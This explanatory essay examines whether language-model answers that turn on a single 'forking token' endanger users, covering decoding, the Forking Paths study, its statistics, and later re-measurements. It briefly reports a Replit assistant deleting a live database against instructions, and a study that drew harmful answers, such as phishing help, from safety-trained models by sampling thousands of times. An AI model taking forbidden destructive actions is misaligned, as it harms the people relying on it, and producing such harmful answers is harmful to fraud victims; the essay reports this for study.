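# Is It Unsafe to Rely on a Single Language Model Answer When One Token Can Change It?

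## How a model writes one answer, and what "one token away" means

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it computes which words are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A person who asks one of them a question normally sees a single answer, not the others it could have produced. At some points, a different word was nearly as likely as the one that appeared and would have led to a different answer. People disagree about how much this should worry those who read one answer and act on it, and the disagreement depends on a few details of how the model generates text.

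### One token at a time

A language model writes in *tokens*, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model takes in the user's prompt and the tokens it has already written, then computes a probability for every token that could come next. Together, these probabilities form the *next-token distribution*. Chance is meant to enter only afterwards, when the software picks one token from the distribution.

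The simplest way to pick is *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable token. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, a paper that defends randomness in language models, write the rule as

$$y_t = \arg\max_w \; p(w \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens already written, and $y_t$ is the next token. In theory this gives the same answer every time, but in practice tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which of two almost tied tokens is chosen.

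The alternative is sampling. The software draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that a token with probability 0.3 comes up in about three draws out of ten. A setting called *temperature*, $T$, makes the draw more random or less. It replaces each probability $p_i$ with

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Below 1, the likely tokens gain probability at the expense of the unlikely ones, and above 1 the differences shrink. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1, which is why "temperature zero" is another name for greedy decoding. Many systems also remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than p. Developers may prefer sampling because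 greedy decoding tends towards repetitive text, as Joshi and colleagues point out, and because random draws give variety, which helps with stories and sometimes with reasoning problems.

With many current models, the company decides how tokens are picked, and users can't turn the randomness off. Chat apps rarely offer such a control, and developers who reach models through a programming interface are losing theirs. *The Temperature Parameter*, a help page from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, lists a default of 1.0 and recommends 0 for code and mathematics, 1.3 for general conversation and 1.5 for poetry. But Google now ignores temperature, top-k and top-p on Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and plans to return an error on later models. It advises developers who want steadier output to write explicit instructions instead. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn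 that the same three settings can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message saying that one of the company's models accepts only the default value of 1.

Whatever the rule, the software adds the chosen token to the input for the next step and does not go back to delete it. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) compares this with human speech. Someone telling a story about a man who woke up in a hotel might say "hole" by mistake, but would be unlikely to go on to tell a story about a hole. A language model might, because "hole" is now part of the text it has to continue.

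### The British head of state

In an example from the same paper, a user asks, "Who is the current British head of state?" The model writes out some reasoning before it answers, beginning with "The current year is". If the next token is "2021", the answer tends to be Queen Elizabeth. If it is "2024", the answer tends to be King Charles, which was correct when Bigelow and colleagues published the example in 2024.

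Suppose, with invented numbers, that "2024" has a probability of 0.7 and "2021" a probability of 0.3. Suppose also that after "2024" the answer is King Charles 97% of the time and Queen Elizabeth 3% of the time. After "2021" it is Queen Elizabeth 95% of the time, and in the remaining 5% the text recovers, perhaps by correcting the year, and ends with King Charles. The chance of each final answer is the sum over both routes to it:

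- Queen Elizabeth: 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.306
- King Charles: 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.97 = 0.694

About three users in ten would read the wrong name. Nearly all of this error comes from one token, since answers that include "2021" account for 0.285 of the 0.306 probability of a wrong name. Checking the model's confidence in the name would not reveal the problem, because "Queen Elizabeth" has a probability of 95% once "2021" is in the text. Bigelow and colleagues make the more general point that uncertainty in the middle of an answer does not show up in its final tokens, because the text before them has almost determined what they will be.

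Temperature changes the odds at both steps. With the same invented numbers, the formula above gives these results:

| Setting | Chance of "2021" | Chance of answering "Queen Elizabeth" |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 16% | 16% |
| Temperature 1 | 30% | 31% |
| Temperature 2 | 40% | 41% |

Greedy decoding fixes this only if the right year is the most probable one. If "2021" has a probability of 0.55 and "2024" has 0.45, greedy decoding writes "2021" and names Queen Elizabeth on every run, while sampling at temperature 1 gives the right answer about 46% of the time.

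An answer is "one token away" from a different one when it contains a *forking token*, which is a token whose exchange for a probable alternative leads to a very different distribution of outcomes. The alternative must be probable because unlikely tokens have little effect on the answers a user is likely to get. Almost any sentence would go astray if someone forced the word "coconut" into the middle of it, but a model would hardly ever write "coconut" there. Bigelow and colleagues counted only alternatives with a probability of at least 5%, and found forking tokens at ordinary content words and even at punctuation marks.

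They also expected most exchanges to change only the surface of the text, and at most steps there are few plausible tokens to exchange. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined mathematics solutions from seven small open models, run with each developer's recommended sampling settings. Between 64% and 78% of the tokens were near-certain choices, where the top token had a probability of roughly 99% or more. Only 2.5% to 4.8% of tokens were something other than the model's top choice at a step where the model was uncertain. In a solution of 500 tokens, that is between 12 and 24 tokens, most of them presumably harmless.

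Token-level brittleness in this sense arises while the model writes its answer, with the prompt held fixed. It differs from sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, where a user who types "end my plan" gets a different result from one who types "cancel my subscription". Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026), who give that example in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the two properties separately. They test consistency by running the same task again under identical conditions, and robustness by rephrasing the instructions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction. A model could do well on one and badly on the other.

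### Variation, error and harm

People who worry about unstable answers often treat three separate complaints as one: that the answer changes from run to run, that it is wrong, and that it harms someone.

An answer can vary without being wrong. A model asked for a story may have Billy wake up in a hotel on one run and in a spaceship on the next without harming anyone. Factual answers also vary harmlessly when only the phrasing changes. Joshi and colleagues call it "semantic stability" when the words differ but the meaning stays the same, and they cite studies in which the full text changed considerably between runs while the final answers were much more stable. For a user's safety, it is therefore more useful to compare what the answers mean than how they are worded.

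An answer can also be wrong without varying, as with the model that puts "2021" on top and decodes greedily. Rabanser and colleagues have a measure that makes this plain. They run each task several times, take the share of successful runs $\hat p$, and score the consistency of the outcome as

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2$$

before averaging over tasks. The score is 1 when the system always succeeds, and it is also 1 when the system always fails. It reaches zero when success is a coin toss. In the head-of-state example, sampling at temperature 1 succeeds with probability 0.694, for a consistency of about 0.15. The greedy model that always answers "Queen Elizabeth" gets a perfect 1.

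Two models can have the same average accuracy but differ in consistency. For example, two models might each answer 70% of a set of ten questions correctly. If the first gets the same seven right on every run, it has a consistency of 1. If the second gets each of the ten right on seven runs out of ten, it has a consistency of 0.16. A tester could find and list the first model's mistakes in advance, but the second model could get any of the ten questions right or wrong on a given run.

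Most wrong answers do little harm. Rabanser and colleagues, who study AI agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as writing text), use a standard formula from safety engineering that calculates risk by multiplying the probability of a violation by its expected severity. They give a minor violation a severity of 0.25 and a grave one a severity of 1. A known weakness of this formula is that it can give the same score to systems that few people would regard as equally safe. For example, a system that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks and one that commits a grave violation in 1% both have a risk of 0.01. Partly for this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety separately.

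A model's unreliability becomes a safety matter for the reader when an error is severe, hard to notice and acted upon. Naming the wrong monarch is easy to notice and seldom matters. A wrong dose of a medicine can be severe and looks the same as a right one to a layperson, but it does no harm if a pharmacist catches it before anyone takes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI, lists cases that meet the conditions more fully, such as legal briefs that cite nonexistent precedents. An invented precedent looks like a real one, and the lawyer has acted on it by filing the brief.

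The same survey lists users' tendency to trust confident-sounding output uncritically as one reason why AI failures raise different concerns from human mistakes. This tendency matters for the last two conditions because a trusting reader checks less and acts sooner. An agent can act on its own error immediately. Rabanser and colleagues describe how an AI assistant from Replit, a software company, deleted a live database although it had been told not to.

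### Three views of the danger

On one view, brittleness is itself a safety problem, because a harmful answer may be one likely token away from a harmless one, and neither the user nor a tester who looks at one run can see how close the harmful answer was.

The opposing view is that sensitivity to single tokens is ordinary sampling variation, which adds no risk beyond the model's error rate. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) measured this sensitivity and traced much of what appears to be there to noise from taking too few samples.

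Others consider errors that recur on every run more dangerous, because asking again does not expose them. They can cite Ko and colleagues, who found that the model is almost certain to pick some of the tokens that make a solution go wrong.

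## The view that forking tokens put users at risk

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* is the main source of the idea that one likely token can separate a good answer from a dangerous one. Bigelow and colleagues, from Harvard University, NTT Research and the University of Chicago, posted the paper in December 2024 and concluded that language models are "often just a single token away from saying something very different". When they presented the work in April 2025 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, their summary mentioned a fork as small as a space in place of a colon. All of their evidence comes from one model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

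They tested a narrower claim, the *Forking Tokens Hypothesis*, which is only that forking tokens exist, not that they are common. They thought forks at unimportant-looking words would be especially revealing, because a model that had planned its answer from the start should reach it whether it begins with "Billy woke" or "Billy awoke". If the answer depends on such a choice, the model probably forms it only while writing.

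### Testing every token of an answer

Bigelow and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer a question with greedy decoding and called the resulting text the *base path*. At each position in the base path, they kept up to ten of the most probable next tokens, leaving out any with a probability below 5%. For each one, they cut the base path at that position, added the token, and had GPT-3.5 finish the answer 30 times. A second model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, extracted the final answer from each completion. Each question used about a million tokens and cost about $2, which limited the study to about 30 questions for most tasks.

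The rollouts give an outcome distribution for each token $w$ at each position $t$, written $o_{t,w}$. Averaging over the tokens that could appear at that position, in proportion to their probabilities, gives the outcome distribution for the position as a whole:

$$o_t = \sum_w p(x_t = w \mid x_{<t}) \; o_{t,w}$$

In the head-of-state example, which uses invented numbers, the probability of "King Charles" is 97% after "2024" and 5% after "2021", and the weighted average is 69%.

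To find forks, Bigelow and colleagues followed $o_t$ from the first token to the last and looked for sudden jumps. They used *change-point detection*, a statistical method that divides a series into stretches, fits a straight line to each, and estimates where one stretch gives way to the next. The method needs a single number at each position, so they took the distance between the current outcome distribution and the one at the start of the answer. Their measure of distance was $L_2$, the square root of the summed squared differences:

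$$d(o, o') = \sqrt{\sum_k (o_k - o'_k)^2}$$

They counted an answer as having a change point if the data favoured at least one change over none by a factor of more than nine. This method can miss some changes because it measures only how far each distribution is from the first, and two different distributions may be equally far from it.

### Mia Sara and other wrong turns

The clearest case comes from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require the model to connect several facts. To answer one of them, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer was Robin Tunney, and hers was the most common name among the rollouts for the first part of the base path. At position 34 the model wrote "Mia", the beginning of "Mia Sara", and from there almost every rollout ended with Mia Sara, an actress born on June 19, 1967. The model then placed her in a film she had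 not appeared in, though by then this second error made little difference to the outcome. When Bigelow and colleagues replaced "Mia" with "Robin", the distribution of answers among the rollouts changed completely.

Greedy decoding did badly here. Robin Tunney was also the most common answer among 300 complete answers sampled from the beginning, but greedy decoding does not account for where most of the possible answers lead.

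On a physics question from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-3.5 wrote an equation that works out to 8.9 m/s², the correct answer. The fork came when it began to write the value. The token "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%, so greedy decoding chose "9" and continued to "9.8 m/s²", which was wrong. The "9" may have been more probable because 9.8 m/s² is the familiar figure for gravity at the Earth's surface. Since the equation is correct and the value is plausible, a reader would have to redo the arithmetic to notice the mistake.

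A fork can lie between two wrong answers. In a word problem about weekly energy consumption from GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, the correct answer, 21, was the most common at the start but disappeared from the rollouts partway through. At a later fork, an opening bracket led mostly to $3,528 and the word "by" led mostly to $504.

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, offer a possible explanation for why a bracket can matter. They found that when the text so far gives a model little information, its predictions move towards the general frequency of tokens in its training data, where punctuation marks are among the most common. Weakening this tendency in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, improved its results on GSM8K, and strengthening it made them worse. A model may therefore choose some punctuation marks because they are common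 and not because they suit the argument, and a new clause or bracket can change how the rest of the solution proceeds.

### How many answers fork

Bigelow and colleagues applied the method to seven tasks. Their results for change points, and for a second measure called survival, were as follows.

| Task | What the model had to do | Answers with a change point | Mean survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Say whether a coin is still heads up after several people flip it or leave it | 0% | 0.20 |
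| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice mathematics problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K | Solve mathematics problems without given options | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions by connecting facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a five-sentence story with one of two given endings | 7% | 0.27 |

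The sample had about 30 questions per task, except for HotpotQA, which had about 54. The percentages therefore correspond to about 68 of 234 answers, or 29%. For most of the other questions, the rollouts favoured one answer throughout.

LastLetter has the highest rate, but many of its change points come when the model writes the answer itself. A model that is unsure of an answer has to settle on one at some point, so a jump there mostly reflects that uncertainty. The same is true of the physics question. The Mia Sara example is stronger evidence of brittleness, because the model made a false statement early in its reasoning and the rest of the answer followed from it.

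The rates also depend on some choices in the analysis. When an outcome distribution barely moved, the detection software rescaled the series and reported false change points. Bigelow and colleagues reduced these false alarms by adding a little random noise to the series and tuning one of the software's settings by hand. In HotpotQA, the second model sometimes recorded two wordings of the same answer as different outcomes, so a change in wording could look like a change in the answer. However, they found nearly the same number of change points with 10 to 20 rollouts per token as with 30, although the smaller samples were subsets of the same data.

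There is also a limit to how far a likely token can move the outcome. The distribution just before a token is an average over everything that could come next, and a token with probability $p$ already makes up a share $p$ of that average. Writing it can therefore move the distribution by at most $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$. The limit is 0.65 for "9", which had a probability of 54%, but only 0.14 for a token at 90%. Yet Bigelow and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's probability and how strong the evidence was for a change point there, and many of the strongest change points fell on highly probable tokens. Given the limit, these change points cannot all be large forks at exactly those tokens. Some may be small movements that the rescaling magnified, and others may be noise or changes that the software placed slightly too early or too late.

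### The survival figures

Change-point detection follows only the base path, so it can miss a token that the model could easily have chosen and that would have led to different outcomes. Bigelow and colleagues included these alternatives by using *survival analysis*, which estimates how long something lasts when it may fail at any step. Here, a failure means choosing a token that leads to a very different outcome distribution. The *hazard* at a position, $h(t)$, is the total probability of the tokens there whose outcome distributions are more than 0.6 away from that of the base path's token. With two possible answers, a distance of 0.6 is a shift of about 42 percentage points, such as from 50–50 to 92–8.

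Getting through the whole answer means avoiding failure at every position, so the standard formula multiplies the chances of doing so:

$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(1 - h(t)\bigr)$$

Small hazards compound under this formula. If the hazard is 0.15 at ten positions in an answer and zero everywhere else, survival is 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 0.20.

The paper prints a different formula, $S(t) = 1 - \prod h(t')$, which gives the chance of avoiding failure in at least one position. In the same example, it gives a survival of 1, as it does whenever any position has zero hazard, and its value never decreases as the answer gets longer. It cannot have produced the means of 0.13 to 0.33 or the falling curves in the paper's charts. Bigelow and colleagues probably calculated the standard product and misprinted it. The version in the conference proceedings has the same formula.

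Even with the standard formula, survival is not the chance that a user would get the same answer again. Once sampling picks a different token, even a harmless one, the rest of the text follows a new path whose hazards the study did not measure. A run that takes a fork can still reach the base path's answer, because the alternative token only makes that answer less likely.

CoinFlip raises a more serious doubt. The task was easy for GPT-3.5, and Bigelow and colleagues write that most of its outcome distributions hardly changed, with the final response certain from the beginning. If almost every rollout ends in the same answer, then so do the rollouts from every token with a probability of 5% or more, since otherwise the overall share of rollouts with that answer would be lower. The hazards should therefore be close to zero and survival close to 1, but the reported mean survival is 0.20, and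 only GSM8K and MMLU have lower means. The paper does not explain the figure.

### How much of this is noise

Two samples of 30 rollouts will differ somewhat even if the tokens they start from make no difference at all. Suppose that both tokens lead to one answer half the time and to another answer the other half. The difference between the two observed shares then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2 \times \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.13$$

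The $L_2$ distance is $\sqrt{2}$ times that difference, so chance alone typically produces a distance of about 0.18. This typical distance rises with the number of possible answers but never exceeds 0.26. Chance would exceed a threshold of 0.6 in only about one comparison in a thousand.

That calculation weights every rollout equally, but Bigelow and colleagues write that they weighted each one by the probability of its text, as in the paper's definition. This counts the probability twice, because likely continuations already turn up more often in a random sample. If one continuation has a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, 30 rollouts will contain about 18 of the first and 12 of the second. Weighting these rollouts by probability raises the first continuation's share from 60% to 69%.

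With long continuations the distortion is much larger. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so a rollout with ten extra tokens at a probability of 0.5 gets about a thousandth of the weight. One or two rollouts can then outweigh the rest. For the same even split between two answers, the noise depends on how many rollouts effectively count:

| Rollouts that effectively count | Typical distance by chance | Chance of exceeding 0.6 |
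|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 22% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |

An experiment on combining answers suggests that the problem is real. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 answers to each GSM8K problem from Google's PaLM-540B and compared ways of choosing among them. Giving each answer an equal vote solved 74.4% of the problems. Weighting each vote by the raw probability of its text solved 59.9%, close to the 56.5% solved by a single greedy answer. That result would be expected if a few texts held most of the weight.

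If the survival analysis used such weights, noise alone could produce low survival values. For example, suppose the alternatives at each of ten positions have a combined probability of 30%, the rollouts split evenly between two answers, and one rollout dominates for each token. About half the alternatives would then look like forks, giving an average hazard of 0.15 and a survival of about 0.20. Bigelow and colleagues report that most answers had a survival below 0.2 at every threshold under 0.9, but this consistency would not rule out noise. When one rollout dominates on each side of the comparison, the distance is either about 0 or about 1.4, so changing the threshold within that range doesn't affect which tokens count as forks.

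Bigelow and colleagues may not have calculated the figures this way. *Forking Fast*, their 2026 re-measurement with more rollouts, describes the same weighting, but its formula for the noise treats all rollouts from one token as equal. If the earlier study also weighted them equally, sampling noise explains very little of the low survival. The weights cannot explain the CoinFlip result in any case, because rollouts that all end in the same answer agree under any weighting. The survival figures also barely correlate with the number of change points. Bigelow and colleagues take this to mean that the two methods find different forks, but it would also happen if one method mostly measured noise.

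The argument that forking tokens endanger users should therefore rest on the change points and the individual examples. A sudden shift that lasts for the rest of the answer, as in the Mia Sara example, is unlikely to happen by chance, but isolated errors at unrelated positions can lower a survival figure.

### From forks to users

The argument that forks endanger users needs three premises:

- The outcome of an answer can turn on one token when another token was also probable.
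- Some of the alternatives lead to false or harmful answers.
- The finished text looks certain even if the model could easily have ended up elsewhere.

If all of these hold, a person who reads one answer and acts on it takes a risk that the answer does not reveal.

The argument goes beyond a complaint about errors because users see no sign of the risk. In the Mia Sara case, Bigelow and colleagues estimated the model's confidence at about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last. They got the final estimate by adding "Therefore, the answer is" to the finished text and reading the probability of the next token. When they asked GPT-3.5 to state its confidence as a percentage, it gave a similarly high figure. As with the head of state, the text already written had nearly determined the name, so neither high figure measures the chance that the answer is true.

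A user cannot tell from the text alone how reliable an answer is. Suppose a model names the right medicine on 99% of runs for one question and on 40% for another. Both answers may be fluent, orderly and confident, so the user has reason to trust them equally. Knowing that the model is right 70% of the time on average would not help the user tell which question is the doubtful one.

The uncertainty is hidden from someone who reads a single answer in an ordinary chat app, but repeated sampling or the token probabilities can reveal it. The 300 complete answers that Bigelow and colleagues sampled did favour Robin Tunney. In the physics question, a developer with access to the token probabilities could have seen that "9" had a probability of only 54%.

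Anecdotal evidence suggests that similar forks occur in a newer model. *Token level forking paths in reasoning traces some examples*, a forum post, describes resampling answers from Qwen3-VL-30B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In a question about anatomy, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 30% to about 80% once the model had written "anterior and lateral to this muscle". The token "anterior" had a probability of only 14%. On these figures, runs that chose a different token there would succeed about 22% of the time. The writer used only 20 rollouts per position and picked the three most interesting examples by hand, so these examples show that such forks can happen but not how often.

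In their study of GPT-3.5, Bigelow and colleagues showed that the alternative answers can be false, but not that they can be harmful. The tasks were puzzles, school mathematics, exam questions, factual questions and short stories. None asked for medical advice or dangerous instructions, and the researchers did not test whether readers believed the wrong answers or acted on them. They say only that sudden changes "could impact user safety", for instance if a model shifts to invented facts or harmful language.

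A fork can also change how a model portrays people without making any statement false. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku write love stories about a nurse. Without further guidance, it tended to write about a woman in a heterosexual relationship. Openings that marked the nurse as a man led to more stories about same-sex couples. Rios-Sialer regards such defaults as a safety problem because they reinforce bias. But the experiment fixed the openings in advance, so it shows how they affected the stories, not how likely the model was to choose them.

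Bigelow and colleagues also suggested that a safety test might mislead if it follows only one path through a conversation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) has since given this some support. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details, to five small models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced one greedy answer to each, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when they sampled 10,000 answers per request. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

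The 74.0% is the share of requests with at least one harmful answer, and a request with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer on each run has a 63% chance of being counted. A request with only safe answers would be just as likely to be counted if an automatic judge wrongly labelled one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful. These harmful answers may have little to do with forking tokens. If a token with a probability of 5% usually led to harm, harmful answers would appear in several runs out of a hundred, not once in thousands. The experiment is stronger evidence that one answer per request is too few for testing a model than that a harmful answer is typically one likely token away.

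The people at risk are also different. The person who asks for a fraudulent email wants the harmful answer, and the victims are those who receive the email. The number of requests matters more to them than the odds on any one run. Angell and colleagues point out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer will still give about one a day if it receives a million requests daily.

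## The view that this is ordinary sampling variation

Some people could accept that forking tokens exist and still deny that they make an answer more dangerous. On this view, a fork is only one of the places where chance affects the text, and the reader's risk depends on how often the answer turns out to be bad. If one run in ten gives a bad answer, the risk is 10%, whether the problem starts at one token or builds up over hundreds.

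### Why forks leave the average unchanged

The argument uses the same weighted average that gives the outcome distribution at each position. Let $r_t$ be the chance that the finished answer will be bad, given the prompt $x$ and the first $t$ tokens. Before the model picks another token, this chance is the average of what it would become after each possible token $w$:

$$r_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x, y_{\le t}) \; r_{t+1}(w)$$

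In the head-of-state example, the risk of getting the answer "Queen Elizabeth" is 30.6% before the model writes the year. It rises to 95% after "2021" and falls to 3% after "2024", but the average of the two, weighted by the probability of each year, is still 30.6%. The same holds at every later token. The share of runs that end badly must therefore equal $r_0$, the risk before the model has written anything. $r_0$ depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings, not on the number of forks. The argument also covers severity, because the expected harm from an answer averages out in the same way.

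Suppose two models each answer a question badly on 10% of runs. In the first, a single token determines whether the answer is bad, raising the risk to 100% on 10% of runs and lowering it to zero on the rest. In the second, each token raises or lowers the risk by one percentage point with equal probability until it reaches zero or 100%. Starting from 10%, this takes 900 tokens on average, and the risk reaches 100% on 10% of runs, so a reader faces the same odds of a bad answer with either model.

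Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BRIAR*, a paper about training models to reason, prove a more general result. If an answer starts with a success probability of $V$, the expected squared changes in that probability add up to $V(1-V)$ over the whole answer. For both of these models the total is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The first model produces it in one step:

$$0.1 \times 0.9^2 + 0.9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.09$$

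The second takes an average of 900 steps, each contributing 0.01². A model with fewer or smaller forks must therefore drift more, unless its prompt already makes the outcome more certain. Yang and colleagues use the result to decide where to focus training, and they write that an early mistake on a hard problem often derails the rest of the reasoning.

The averaging also explains why looking only at failures can make forks seem worse than they are. In the example, every run that ends badly went from a risk of 10% to a risk of 100%, so tracing it back will turn up places where the risk rose. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) proves the matching fact for successes, that the success probability rises on average among runs that end correctly, even though its average over all runs stays the same. For errors, suppose the next token is equally likely to raise the risk from 10% to 15% or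 to lower it to 5%. Three-quarters of the runs that end badly will have taken the riskier token, so their average risk after this step is 12.5%.

The Mia Sara answer was wrong, so the chance of the right name had to fall to zero at some point. The experiment showed that most of the fall came at one token.

However, the argument assumes the settings don't change. As in the head-of-state example, greedy decoding can remove an error at a fork or produce it on every run. Forks add no risk when the model and settings are fixed, but a developer could raise or lower the risk at a fork by changing how the software picks that one token.

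### Measuring forks with more rollouts

Another argument is that much of the apparent sensitivity to single tokens isn't real. *Forking Fast*, published by Bigelow and colleagues in August 2026, tested this by repeating the forking-paths method with far more rollouts. Bigelow also led the 2024 study that raised concerns about forks. Silico, an AI agent from the company Goodfire, carried out the new research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

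The study used two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The second model reasons at length before it answers. Both answered the 100 multiple-choice questions in tinyMMLU, a shortened version of MMLU. The researchers ran 200 rollouts per alternative token instead of 30, and 1,000 for two questions. They sampled at every token for Llama but only at every sentence for the reasoning model, because its answers are much longer. The main dataset took 1.77 billion tokens.

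"Noise" in this study means error in the researchers' estimates, not randomness in the answer a user receives. If two answers are equally likely, an estimate of either one's probability is typically off by about 9 percentage points with 30 rollouts, 3.5 with 200, and 1.6 with 1,000.

For independent samples, this error should shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the number of rollouts, so that four times as many rollouts halve it. Bigelow and colleagues checked by splitting the 1,000 rollouts into separate groups and measuring how much the groups disagreed. They used the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

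$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

A distance of 0.20 means that a fifth of the probability moved from some answers to others. On logarithmic axes, the expected law appears as a line with a slope of −0.5, and the measured slope was −0.49. The full set of 100 questions gave slopes between −0.46 and −0.48.

This close match is weak evidence on whether the model's odds are steady from token to token, because independent samples follow the same law even if the true curve is jagged. The curves themselves are better evidence. They became smoother as the number of rollouts grew, except at a few points where the outcome changed sharply. The researchers also smoothed each curve by averaging neighbouring positions between its change points, which would have made the estimates worse if the odds jumped at every token. With 30 rollouts at every token of Llama's answers, this smoothing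 improved accuracy as much as collecting 7.3 times as many rollouts would have.

The large forks appear to be more than sampling variation. Bigelow and colleagues analysed them separately by looking for neighbouring positions whose distributions differed by more than a threshold. The analysis included 35 questions at a threshold of 0.15 and 21 at 0.20. These appear to be all the questions with forks that large, which would mean that about a third of the 100 questions had one at the lower threshold and about a fifth at the higher. Smoothing no longer helped at 0.15, and at 0.20 it was slightly worse than the raw data.

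Chance could account for some of the 35. With 200 rollouts at each position and even odds between two answers, two neighbouring estimates would differ by more than 0.15 about once in 370 comparisons, or about once in every two 200-token answers. They would differ by more than 0.20 only about once in 16,000 comparisons, so chance is a less likely explanation for the 21.

These results suggest that fewer words can swing an answer than it first appeared. Most of the small movements in a chart based on 30 rollouts are probably estimation error, which is another reason to distrust the 2024 survival figures. But the results also confirm, in two more models, that the odds stay level or drift slowly for long stretches and then change suddenly.

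Both models are small, and the questions are all of one kind. The results for the reasoning model don't show the effect of single tokens, because the researchers sampled it sentence by sentence. In one of that model's examples, continuations from after the fork no longer reached any answer, so a fork may also determine whether the model finishes at all. The paper is about the computation needed to measure forks and does not discuss whether they harm users.

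### Steady totals, changing answers

People who regard the variation as ordinary can also point to test scores that hardly change between runs. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes three runs of each model on each benchmark with only the random seed changed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one percentage point. Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, gave three commercial models 993 questions about Scrum, a method of organising software projects. They ran each combination of model and prompt five times, and the best and worst runs never differed by more than 1.6 points.

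A total can stay steady while many of the answers behind it change, because questions that go from right to wrong offset questions that go from wrong to right. Suppose question $i$ comes out right with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. The standard deviation of the total score on $n$ questions is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}$$

If a test has 1,000 questions and the model gets each one right on 90% of runs, the standard deviation of its score is just under one percentage point. Yet about 180 questions will change between any two runs, 90 from right to wrong and 90 from wrong to right.

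The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate the number of changing answers from the spread of the totals. The largest standard deviation that Vilar and colleagues found was 0.583 points, for GPT-5 mini, and the smallest was 0.1 points, for Gemini 3 Flash. If the questions vary independently, about 67 of the 993 answers changed between right and wrong from one run to the next for GPT-5 mini, and about two for Gemini 3 Flash. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the true numbers could be quite different. Still, a one-point spread can be compatible with many answers changing, and a much smaller spread on a large test suggests that few are.

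Direct counts of how often answers change between runs differ widely. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 answered 200 questions about water chemistry by running a simulator. Over four runs, it got 42 questions right every time, 40 wrong every time, and 118 right only some of the time. The total score had a standard deviation of about 5.5 percentage points. Independent coin tosses on those 118 questions would have produced a standard deviation of only 2.7 points, so some runs must have been better or worse across many questions at once. The model also had to write simulator inputs and search long output files, which gave it more chances to go wrong than a short written answer would.

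Alam (2026), in *What the Window Does Not Contain*, found much less change in a document-reading task. Twelve model configurations answered each question about venture-financing documents 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. The ten larger ones gave differing answers on only 6 to 29 of about 427 questions. The other two, both versions of a one-billion-parameter model, did so on 132 and 162.

Even an average rate of change can mislead, because it can overstate the risk for some verdicts and understate it for others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models repeatedly compared the same pairs of answers. Across 29 questions, both reversed their verdict about 14% of the time on average. But one model never changed its verdict on 8 of the questions and the other never did on 10, while each changed more than 20% of the time on 8 others. In the worst cases, the verdict was close to a coin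 toss.

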